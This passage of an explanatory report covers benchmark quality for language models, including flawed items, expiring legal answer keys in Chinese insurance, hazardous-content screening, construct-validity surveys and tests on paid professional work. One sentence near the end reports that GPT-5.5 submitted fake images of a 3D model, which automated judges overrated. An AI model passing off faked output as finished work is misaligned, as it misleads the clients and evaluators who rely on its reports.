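BenchMarker's results suggest that in seven of the 12 benchmarks, more than 90% of items broke at least two writing rules. Items from educators' exams broke fewer rules than items by crowd workers or language models, but they were more often online, frequently on flashcard and tutoring sites. An insurance benchmark that draws on certification exams, as CUFEInse partly does, probably has clearer questions but a greater risk that models have memorised the answers.

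On average across the benchmarks, models scored 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 84% on the rest. In the paired experiment by Pham and colleagues, by contrast, most of the faults that affected students' scores raised them. The most common faults in the benchmarks were unclear questions and awkward grammar, which are less likely to give the answer away. The two groups of items may also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

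#### Which flaws change the ranking

Balepur and colleagues ranked ten models before and after removing flawed items. Removing leaked items or items with shortcuts did not change the ranking, but removing items that broke two or more writing rules moved some models by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth.

When the team removed the same number of items at random, Gemini still rose to second and Claude still fell to third, so the writing errors account for roughly one place of each model's change in rank. Moore and Diana add that the well-written items may cover different content from the flawed ones, so the new ranking does not show how the models would rank if the flawed items were fixed.

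Repair is difficult to automate. Three language models rewrote TruthfulQA items after seeing a list of each item's errors. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items gained a new error. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with extra options written by a language model, has a similar problem. One of its questions asks how an element's atomic number changes. The keyed answer is "zero", but another option, "does not change", is equally correct.

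### What automated readers overlook

Language models are good at spotting faults that are visible in the text itself. In a dental study that Moore and Diana review, GPT-4 found all 7 duplicate questions but only 1 of 6 wrong or missing answers and 1 of 23 off-topic questions. A benchmark builder could therefore use a model to remove duplicates but should not rely on it to check that questions fit the syllabus.

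Stanford AI Lab reports that OpenAI's o1 identified invalid items among the first 100 GSM8K questions with 98% precision. But about 28 of the roughly 30 invalid items were grader errors, which a model can recognise by comparing two forms of the same number. Only about two had a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question, too few to show whether o1 could find such faults in a professional field.

### Sound items that look wrong, and the reverse

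Hard but sound items can look just like items with wrong keys. Land and Bikel assumed that every key in GPQA was correct, because specialists had written and validated the questions, yet their method flagged six of its 165 items. On these items, weak models seemed to guess at random while strong models agreed on one tempting wrong option, the kind a skilled question writer tries to create. Some of the six keys may be wrong, but only a specialist can tell. For this reason, Zhai and colleagues gave experts the results of repeated model attempts as evidence instead of treating those results as final.

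Sound items can also be flagged wrongly if they test a skill that few other items test. A model with excellent legal knowledge may calculate badly, so a sound actuarial item can correlate weakly with the total score on a mostly legal test. Comparing actuarial items only with one another would reduce this problem.

An item has no correlation if all the models give the same answer. If that answer matches a mistaken key, the error goes unnoticed, as it would have in PetroBench's screening. If it contradicts the key, the item is highly suspect, but the curve-fitting method has to leave it out. Land and Bikel checked the 27 items of this second kind by hand and judged 22 of the keys wrong and the other five a matter of taste.

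An adversarial filter can leave a benchmark with only items that every available model fails. In that case, correlations are uninformative until newer models start to solve some of the items.

Builders can instead look for items on which models choose the same wrong option. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports 134 such items in a benchmark of questions about images, using only three models. The number depends on the choice of models, and nobody has yet confirmed how many of the items are flawed. The audit's methods also failed on a yes-or-no benchmark, where models that miss a question must all give the same wrong answer. In a pharmacology test that Moore and Diana describe, flagging questions on which two models agreed against the answer key caught only 35% of the defective questions, and nearly half of the flagged questions were not defective.

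Another problem is that the models checking the items often belong to the same family as the models being tested. Google's Gemini models checked items against 12 of BenchMarker's 19 writing rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place after the flagged items were removed. A judge model may flag an item as unclear for the same reason that a related model gets it wrong, so removing such items could raise the related model's rank. The result may also be a coincidence, since two smaller Gemini models stayed at the bottom of the ranking. Repeating the check with judge models from a different developer would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of judge.

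### Using the checks before and after release

Before release, a benchmark's builder can run the writing and leak checks on every item and have a varied set of models answer the whole benchmark. If most of the strongest models disagree with the answer key on an item, it should go to a specialist, who solves it blind. Deleting such items automatically would favour models that agree with the majority.

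The specialist should also receive some randomly chosen unflagged items, without being told which items were flagged. The flaws found in the unflagged items can be used to estimate how many the automated checks missed. For a benchmark like CUFEInse, reviewing 200 flagged and 200 unflagged items at 20 minutes each would take about 133 hours.

After a benchmark is released, the evidence improves as more organisations test their models. Truong and colleagues recommend updating the set of models every quarter. Old answers remain useful, so repeating the analysis takes little work if developers publish their results for each item. Most grader errors are also found only at this stage, because a builder cannot foresee every way a future model might write a correct answer.

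## Compliance screening: law, privacy and hazardous content

Benchmark builders use compliance screening to find questions that identify a real patient, copy a protected exam or reveal a dangerous method. Patterns in model answers cannot show these problems, although they can point to an answer key that a new law has made wrong. Compliance screening consists of five jobs, each with its own rules and kind of specialist.

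| Job | Who can do it | Rule | What happens to a failing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep keys in line with current law | A lawyer or regulatory specialist in the field | The law in force on a stated date | Add a date, change the key or retire the item |
| Remove personal data | A privacy specialist, with the item's author | Data protection law | Disguise the details or drop the item |
| Withhold hazardous knowledge | Scientists in the field, then export-control lawyers | The scientists' judgement of the risk, and export law | Remove the item or keep it in a private set |
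| Respect exam copyright | Whoever obtained the exam, with a lawyer if in doubt | Copyright law and the exam board's licence | Get permission, rewrite or drop |
| Avoid content that a regulator restricts | A specialist in that country's content rules | Official lists of prohibited content | Reword or remove |

Zhou and colleagues used a regulatory policy team for CUFEInse. Such a team is well suited to questions of insurance law and restricted content, but less clearly suited to deciding whether a benchmark may reproduce the wording of a certification exam.

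### How a correct key expires

Chinese life insurance offers a clear example, because the ceiling on guaranteed interest has fallen three times since 2023. The ceiling applies to the interest rate that an insurer builds into a policy's price. On an ordinary life policy, whose contract fixes the benefits in advance, this rate works as a guarantee. Suppose a lecturer wrote the following question in June 2023, with 3.5% as the key:

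> What is the highest guaranteed interest rate that a Chinese insurer may build into a new ordinary life policy?

Liu (刘, 2026), in *最新预定利率研究值1.9% 保险产品“不降息”*, an article on the latest official reference rate, traces the cuts that followed as market interest rates declined.

| Period | Ceiling for new ordinary policies |
|---|---|
| Until July 2023 | 3.5% |
| August 2023 to August 2024 | 3.0% |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 2.5% |
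| Since September 2025 | 2.0% |

The lecturer's key became wrong within about two months, and it now rewards models that only learned the old figure.

An answer key can also become outdated before anyone uses the benchmark. CUFEInse appeared in November 2025, two months after the third cut, so any question about the ceiling that a teacher wrote that summer would have needed a new key by publication. If 5% of CUFEInse's safety and compliance items had outdated keys, a model that knew the current law would lose one point out of 100, slightly more than the gap between sixth and tenth place.

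Phan and colleagues told the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam to make sure that law questions are time-bounded, and suggested adding "as of 2024" to the text. A year is too coarse for this question. On 2 August 2024 the regulator issued a notice lowering the ceiling from 3% to 2.5%, effective 1 September (Wu, 2024, in *Life Insurance*). Both figures are therefore correct "as of 2024", so the question must give a full date.

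The question also has to name the kind of policy, as the lecturer's does. The current ceiling is 2% for ordinary policies, 1.75% for participating policies (which share the insurer's profits with customers) and 1% for universal policies (which credit interest to an account). The word "new" is necessary too, because a customer who bought a policy in 2022 may still have the old 3.5% rate.

### Dating a question or retiring it

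A full date in a question keeps its answer key correct even if the law later changes, and lets a builder compare scores from different years. But a benchmark full of questions dated July 2025 only measures how well a model knows the law as it stood then, which may not be enough for an insurer selling policies in 2027.

The alternative is to leave the question undated and retire it when the ceiling changes. This tests the knowledge the insurer needs, but somebody has to monitor the rules behind every question, and scores from before and after a deletion are no longer comparable. Questions on fast-changing rules also disappear first, so the benchmark drifts towards law that rarely changes. Updating the answer key instead keeps the topic in the test, but the builder then has to rescore every earlier model.

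Most legal questions are better written with the date of the law they test, because their answers then stay correct even if nobody maintains them. A benchmark builder who wants to test current law can keep a small set of undated questions, each with a recheck date and a named person responsible for it.

Some changes in the law are predictable enough that the person in charge of an item knows roughly when to check it. Since January 2025 the regulator has tied the ceiling to a reference rate that the Insurance Association of China publishes quarterly. If the ceiling is at least 0.25 percentage points above the reference rate for two quarters in a row, insurers must lower it for new policies and finish the switch within two months. The gap was 0.37 points in April 2025 and 0.51 in July, which triggered the September cut. In October 2026 it was 0.10. Liu cites an estimate by the broker Zhongtai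 Securities that the reference rate will reach 1.72% in the second quarter of 2027 if market rates stay where they are. The gap would then be 0.28 points, and Zhongtai does not rule out another cut later that year.

The formula also makes a better question possible:

> A Chinese rule of January 2025 requires insurers to lower the ceiling on guaranteed interest if that ceiling is at least 0.25 percentage points above the reference rate for two quarters running. The ceiling is 2.5%. The reference rate was 2.13% last quarter and is 1.99% now. Must insurers lower the ceiling?

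The answer is yes and will not change, because the question supplies both the rule and the figures. The item no longer tests whether a model remembers the ceiling, but an insurer can look that up in a minute. Applying a rule correctly to a case is closer to the work an insurer would want to hand over to a model.

### Personal data and borrowed exam questions

Changing the name is not enough to disguise a real customer, so a privacy specialist would normally also change the diagnosis, the sum insured and the dates. These changes can make the answer key wrong. Ms Lin's insurer cancelled her policy five days before the two-year deadline. If her case came from a real file and the specialist moved each date a few days at random, the cancellation could fall after the deadline, and the correct answer would change from $0 to $300,000.

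Moving all the dates by the same number of days preserves the intervals, but it may put the case in a period when the law was different. An invented case avoids the problem, but it tends to be tidier than a real one, without the missing letters and contradictory forms that make claims work difficult.

Compliance screening comes last in CUFEInse's pipeline and in the example of Ms Lin, which adds to the risk because cross-reviewers do not see edits made at this stage. If the specialist changes an item, it should go back to a second expert, who solves the new version blind.

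Exam questions raise a different issue, copyright, because the board that wrote an exam usually owns the wording. Phan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by accepting only questions that were original work or substantial syntheses of published information. Reviewers were to discard a question, by scoring it 0, if a web search could find it. These rules were mainly meant to stop models from looking up answers, but they also reduced the copyright risk.

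Builders who want to keep exam material can pay for a licence or rewrite the questions. Rewriting is cheaper but can introduce flaws, as seems to have happened when builders converted physics exercises into benchmark items.

### Three ways to handle hazardous knowledge

Some questions are accurate and legal to write but unwise to publish. The simplest response is to ban a subject, as Humanity's Last Exam does with any content related to weapons of mass destruction. Reviewers can apply such a ban in seconds, and it removes little from a general test of academic knowledge. It may occasionally exclude harmless questions, such as one on the history of arms control.

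Researchers who want to know whether a model could help an attacker cannot exclude hazardous subjects altogether. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a public test for this purpose, with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The project cost more than $200,000. The questions cover knowledge closely related to dangerous material, such as a preliminary to it or one of its components, but leave out the most dangerous material itself.

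This makes the test a proxy. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

The screening had three steps:

1. Specialists flagged questions that they considered sensitive, and the team excluded these immediately.
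2. Two further specialists judged every biology and chemistry question, because advisers had located most of the concerns in those two fields.
3. Outside lawyers helped the team to assess the publication against US export controls, which restrict the transfer abroad of military technology and of civilian technology with military uses.

The lawyers checked whether the material was legal to publish, while the scientists checked whether it could help an attacker. Legal material can still be hazardous, so neither check can replace the other.

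Li and colleagues also report how many questions their compliance stage removed, which is rare. They took out 122 sensitive biosecurity questions and kept 1,520, so the removed questions were 7.4% of the two groups combined. The reviewers may not have found every sensitive question. If they caught 84%, as in the earlier calculation for two independent reviewers, about 23 sensitive questions are still in the public set.

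Missing a hazardous question in compliance screening is worse than missing an error in ordinary review, because developers can correct a wrong answer key after release but cannot recall a dangerous answer from everyone who has downloaded it. It therefore makes sense to remove a question if even one specialist doubts that it is safe, without waiting for a second opinion or trying to fix it.

A third approach is to control who sees the questions. Virologists wrote and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover laboratory methods and finding out why an experiment has failed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material but still measures knowledge with possible harmful uses. Its developers have good reason to restrict access, since the same practical advice can help both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker.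 Restricting access also helps to keep the answers out of training data, as with FrontierMath.

### China's question banks serve a different purpose

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known by its number, GB/T 45654-2025, is a Chinese standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to organisations that offer generative AI services to the public, which would include an insurer with a public chatbot. It is not a rule about benchmarks, although readers could easily mistake it for one because it also deals with test questions and sensitive content. An appendix describes three question banks that providers can use to test their own services. The Chinese original gives the pass marks.

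| Bank | Minimum size | Contents | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks on an official list, including incitement, discrimination and breaches of privacy | At least 90% of answers free of these risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 17 of the risks, covering prohibited content and discrimination | The service refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | Topics such as Chinese history and culture, gender and health | The service refuses at most 5% |

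The third bank is useful because a service could pass the other two by refusing almost everything. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the first bank and at least 300 from each of the others, and the provider updates all three at least once a month.

The provider needs questions that try to draw out discrimination or private information, because without them it can't test whether the model produces either. A sensitivity reviewer for an insurance benchmark would remove many of the same questions. An insurer can't substitute a good CUFEInse score for the provider's testing, because CUFEInse mostly measures whether a model knows insurance.

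Monthly updates help a provider check whether its service is safe now, but they would make scores on a research benchmark hard to compare, because models tested in January and June would have answered different questions. The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve their model and then test it again. If developers trained on a research benchmark in this way, its scores would soon mean very little.

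The standard's rules on privacy and copyright concern training data. A provider needs a person's consent, or another legal basis, before training on their personal information, and must respect other people's intellectual property. These rules do not apply to a university team that only publishes a benchmark, although ordinary privacy and copyright law does. Careless screening can still cause trouble for others, because a provider might later collect training data from published items that include, for example, a real customer's diagnosis.

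A separate standard from the Chinese regulator, GB/T 45288.2-2025, *Artificial Intelligence: Large-scale Model, Part 2* (2025), gives guidance on metrics, methods and data sets for evaluating what models can do.

### When screening removes the cases that matter

Compliance work consists largely of recognising rule violations, so a good test of it has to include examples of them. An overcautious reviewer might delete a question about marketing copy because the advertisement in it breaks the sales rules, even though the question tests whether the model can spot the breach. Reviewers need an instruction that distinguishes items that describe violations from items that are themselves violations.

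Privacy screening can distort a test in a similar way. The insurance claims that are hardest to disguise are often unusual, such as those involving a rare disease or a fire that made the news. Removing them leaves the routine claims, which models probably handle better, and the score then overstates how well a model would handle an insurer's real files.

Li and colleagues tested whether their own screening had this effect. They kept the 122 removed questions as a private set and gave it to two models, which scored about as well on it as on the public biosecurity questions. Scores on the two sets were also similar after the team used a technique called unlearning to erase hazardous knowledge from both models. The public questions therefore seem representative of the removed ones. But with only 122 questions, each score on the private set has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the test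 could have missed a moderate difference in difficulty. The models were also small, and a stronger model's scores on the two sets might differ more.

Benchmark builders in other fields can copy this design. An insurance team, for example, could keep its removed items in a private file and run several models on both the removed and retained items to see whether screening has made the benchmark easier.

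Educational testing offers a way to check the reviewers' judgement as well. Exam publishers ask sensitivity panels to flag questions that may offend some candidates or put them at a disadvantage. Statisticians can check the predictions of disadvantage by comparing how candidates from different groups with the same total score did on each question. If one group did much worse on a question, it may depend on something other than the subject, such as familiarity with a sport.

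Suppose a panel flags 20 of 100 questions, and the results show a large gap between groups on 10 of the 100. Flagging at random would catch about two of those 10. A panel that caught eight can evidently recognise unequal difficulty. If it caught only two, it did no better than chance, and most of the deletions did nothing to reduce unequal difficulty. This comparison does not measure whether questions are offensive, which they can be without being harder for anyone.

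A benchmark builder could apply the same method to models. If a reviewer suspects that a question implicitly relies on Chinese law, the builder can compare how Chinese and American models with similar total scores do on it. A large gap would support the suspicion, though the American models might simply know less about Chinese insurance. Naming the country in the question and rerunning the models would help to distinguish the two explanations.

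Restricted questions are also harder to audit, as with FrontierMath's private problems. The Virology Capabilities Test has 172 questions that need images and 107 that are text-only. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. These questions may demand very specialised experience, or some answer keys may be wrong, but only people with access to the questions can find out which.

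This is a reason to arrange an audit before restricting the questions, or to give a few outsiders supervised access afterwards. Two virologists who each spent half an hour on every text-only question would need about 107 hours in total. They could publish how many answer keys they rejected, and the kinds of reasons, without revealing any questions.

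## Surveys of benchmark practice and the link to professional work

Even if an audit found every answer key correct, the questions might still measure the wrong thing. Ms Lin's repaired question is clear, correct and on the syllabus, but it gives the model every date it needs. A claims handler usually has to find those dates in a file or ask the customer for them. Two surveys have examined how benchmark builders deal with this problem of construct validity, and several newer studies test models on actual professional work.

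### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues used keywords to find 2,189 papers on language-model benchmarks in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing up to 2024. A language model screened these down to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
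|---|---|
| Define the ability tested | 78.2% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Choose items because they are easy to obtain | 12.3% entirely, another 27.0% partly |
| Choose at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Use statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models | 16.0% |
| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, so only about 41% of the papers tested an ability with a widely accepted definition. A definition of "claims handling" would probably be contested too, since some insurers would include spotting fraud or calming an angry customer.

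Choosing questions because they are easy to obtain can distort a test in ways that reviewers won't notice when they check each question separately. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score therefore does not predict how well a model would handle more awkward numbers. Old insurance exams may have the same limitation.

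The neglect of statistics matters even for a benchmark as large as CUFEInse. If items count equally within each of its five dimensions, a total score of about 80 has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. Two models' scores would need to differ by about 1 point before chance in the selection of items became an unlikely explanation for the gap, and the models in sixth and tenth place are closer than that. An item-by-item comparison might separate some of the models, but Zhou and colleagues do not publish one.

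The survey's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a version of kappa, which corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability precisely and state what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability, for instance by checking that a strict answer format does not cost models points.
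3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks.
4. Explain the limits of any reused exam or data set.
5. Check whether models have already seen the items, and keep some items private.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures something important in practice.

A builder can follow most of this advice and still publish wrong answer keys. Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K and judge the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics. They credit the human checks made before its release but do not discuss its invalid items. The checklist is a good guide to designing a benchmark, but specialists still have to solve the items to check the answer keys.

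### Where medical benchmarks are weakest

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria. A benchmark scores 0 if it does not meet a criterion, 1 if it partly meets it and 2 if it fully meets it. GPT-4o drafted the scores from each benchmark's paper and public documents. One of three researchers then checked the draft against the evidence and set the final score, and all three discussed doubtful cases at weekly meetings.

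| Stage | Average score | One common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 74.5% | 50% follow no formal medical standard, such as the international classification of diseases |
| Data | 74.7% | 55% have no clear data audit or expert review |
| Scoring method and software | About 52% | 89% do not test whether small changes to the input alter a model's answers |
| Evidence of validity | 49.1% | Only one benchmark compared its scores with clinical performance |
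| Documentation and upkeep | 66.2% | 80% have no clear maintenance plan |

The paper's main text describes the third stage as the least developed, but its detailed results put the fourth slightly lower. Either way, builders did better at collecting questions than at finding out what the scores mean. The 55% figure also raises doubts about the answer keys, because more than half of these benchmarks have no clear step at which a specialist could have found a wrong answer.

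Some of these low scores may reflect poor documentation rather than poor work, since the researchers gave the lower score whenever the evidence was vague. They may also have anchored on GPT-4o's drafts. Chen, Yu and colleagues defend using the drafts because people working alone tend to miss evidence in long documents. That defence is fair for a factual criterion, such as whether a licence exists, but weaker for a judgement about whether tasks are realistic. The three researchers agreed well on five benchmarks that they all scored, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78.

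### Whose work the syllabus describes

Chen, Yu and colleagues also measured coverage. They added the number of disease groups and hospital departments in each benchmark and divided by the total number of both. The average across benchmarks was 21.8%. This formula gives low scores to benchmarks that deliberately cover one specialty, and it weights rare and common disease groups equally. Mental disorders are common, but few benchmarks cover them, partly because interviews and life histories are harder to turn into standard questions than X-rays.

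An insurance benchmark based on a university syllabus can have similar gaps. University courses divide insurance into theories, such as contract law and actuarial mathematics, but claims departments work file by file, and a single file may involve law, medicine and arithmetic. CUFEInse was built in consultation with companies, but its theory questions still follow the university curriculum.

Reviewers who remove off-syllabus items can widen the gap. Suppose a question includes Ms Lin's hospital report and asks whether her heart condition began before she applied for the policy. An insurance lecturer might remove it as a medical question, but a claims handler has to answer it before the two-year limit matters. Removing such questions could also hide a serious weakness. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came third on CUFEInse overall but earned less than half the marks for finding disease risks in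 a medical examination report.

Before deleting an item as off-syllabus, a builder should therefore ask a practitioner whether the task comes up at work. If it does, the builder should add the missing topic to the syllabus. The builder would still delete the question about which drug Ms Lin should take, because claims handlers don't decide that.

Benchmark builders can also start from a list of jobs instead of a list of subjects. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They excluded 21 that did not suit a standardised test, such as those involving physical labour or results that take time to appear. In later checks, they removed projects that required contact with other people. The final 240 projects cover 23 categories.

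These exclusions make testing practical, but they also remove some of what makes freelance work difficult, such as a client who keeps changing the brief. A model's score therefore applies only to projects that a client can fully specify at the start.

Some benchmark builders reject the aim of representing the whole economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that a test of leading models should focus on the fields where those models will matter most, so they omit government and real estate from their benchmark. This choice is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but an insurer would do better to weight topics by its own workload.

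### When there are too few specialists

Broader coverage requires more specialists, and small professions may not have enough. One example is life-cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. For *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), 17 practitioners reviewed 11 models' answers to 22 tasks and judged that 37% of the answers contained inaccurate or misleading information.

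The team collected 168 usable reviews, about ten per reviewer. If every model answered every task, there were 242 answers, so at least 74 had no review. Only a few answers had more than one review, too few to calculate how well the reviewers agreed, so the 37% depends largely on one reviewer's opinion of each answer.

Donaldson and colleagues asked for at least five years' experience and required reviewers to log in, but they also took reviewers' word about their qualifications. They had advertised partly on social media, so an unqualified volunteer could have taken part. A short qualifying task, like the trial task that Xpertbench gave its writers, would have reduced this risk, though it might have put off some of the few real experts.

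Two experts in this field can disagree without either being wrong. Estimates of bioenergy emissions range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, depending on what the analyst counts and what they assume about the soil. Recruiting more reviewers would reveal this disagreement but not remove it, so the question has to specify what to count and what to assume, just as an insurance question has to specify which country's rules apply.

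### What happens when patients use the model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led from Oxford, that tested whether a model that passes an exam helps the people who use it. Neither survey tested this. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

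The team then asked 1,298 members of the British public to imagine themselves in these scenarios and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each participant chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition.

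| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Users often left out important symptoms, including in the opening messages of 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change a model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

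Bean, Payne and colleagues also tested the models on 236 licensing exam questions from MedQA that covered the same conditions. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

Replacing the public with simulated patients did not solve the problem. The simulated users, played by language models, named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. This is a reason for caution about *MentalHospital* (2026), which simulates psychiatric consultations. In that study, medical trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 points across five objective measures, and experts beat it by 37. These gaps might be quite different with real patients.

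The Oxford trial used models that are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Its participants were not actually ill, so they lacked a real patient's fear and first-hand knowledge. However, a few debatable answer keys would not explain the result, because random assignment gave every group the same scenarios and marking.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% of paid projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent can do an entire job without help. Mazeika and colleagues bought past work from freelancers, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The projects range from 3D animation to data analysis and took the professionals 28.9 hours on average. The agent gets the same brief and files. Human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

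In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the best result was 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. The setup around the models improved as well as the models themselves. By July, it included a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for changes, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project.

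Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, also gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam, so readers can compare an exam with paid work.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |

The same model scores highest on both tests, but exam scores poorly predict how the other models do on the index. GPT-6 Astra is 10.5 points behind Opus 5.5 on the exam but only about one project behind on the index. Fable 5.2 beats Fable 5.1 by 8.6 points on the exam but completes more than twice as many projects. Four models are too few to establish a general relationship, and an insurance exam might predict insurance work better than a general academic test predicts freelance design.

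Grading real work has problems too. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but at a pass rate of 2.5%, they would agree about 95% of the time by chance. Agreement will be more informative now that the best agent passes over 40%.

The pass rule also makes a large difference. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models averaged 65% on a detailed marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A report can earn most of the marks and still contain a mistake that makes it unusable.

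### Why exam questions are still useful

Exam-style questions are much cheaper to score. If an evaluator spends half an hour on each of the index's 240 projects, grading one agent takes 120 hours, while a program can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers almost immediately. Using an AI model to judge the projects would save money, but 新智元 reports that automated judges overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and an evaluator could discover they were fake only by opening the 3D model.

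Large sets of exam questions also allow finer comparisons. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the index can't reliably separate the three weaker models in the table. CUFEInse's margin is under 1 point. Developers need that precision to tell whether a small change to training has helped, though flawed questions could cancel the benefit.

The best argument for exam questions is that they help locate a model's weakness. A project may fail for dozens of reasons, whereas Ms Lin's question tests whether a model knows when a contract begins. Donaldson and colleagues chose short answers partly for this reason. The Oxford researchers also relied on an exam-like test. The models scored high on the full scenarios, so the users' poor results were not simply due to gaps in the models' medical knowledge. A wrong answer key makes this diagnosis unreliable. In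 the physics audit, most apparent model errors turned out to be faults in the questions or graders.

An insurer could therefore use an exam to eliminate weak models, then test the remaining ones on complete case files, as InsClaimBench does. Finally, it could run a trial with its own staff, for example by giving 40 claims handlers 20 closed files each and letting a random half of the handlers use the model. With 400 decisions in each group, the insurer could detect a difference in accuracy of about 10 percentage points, or a somewhat larger one if the handlers vary a lot in skill. It should also save the conversations to see whether handlers use the model's correct answers in their final decisions.
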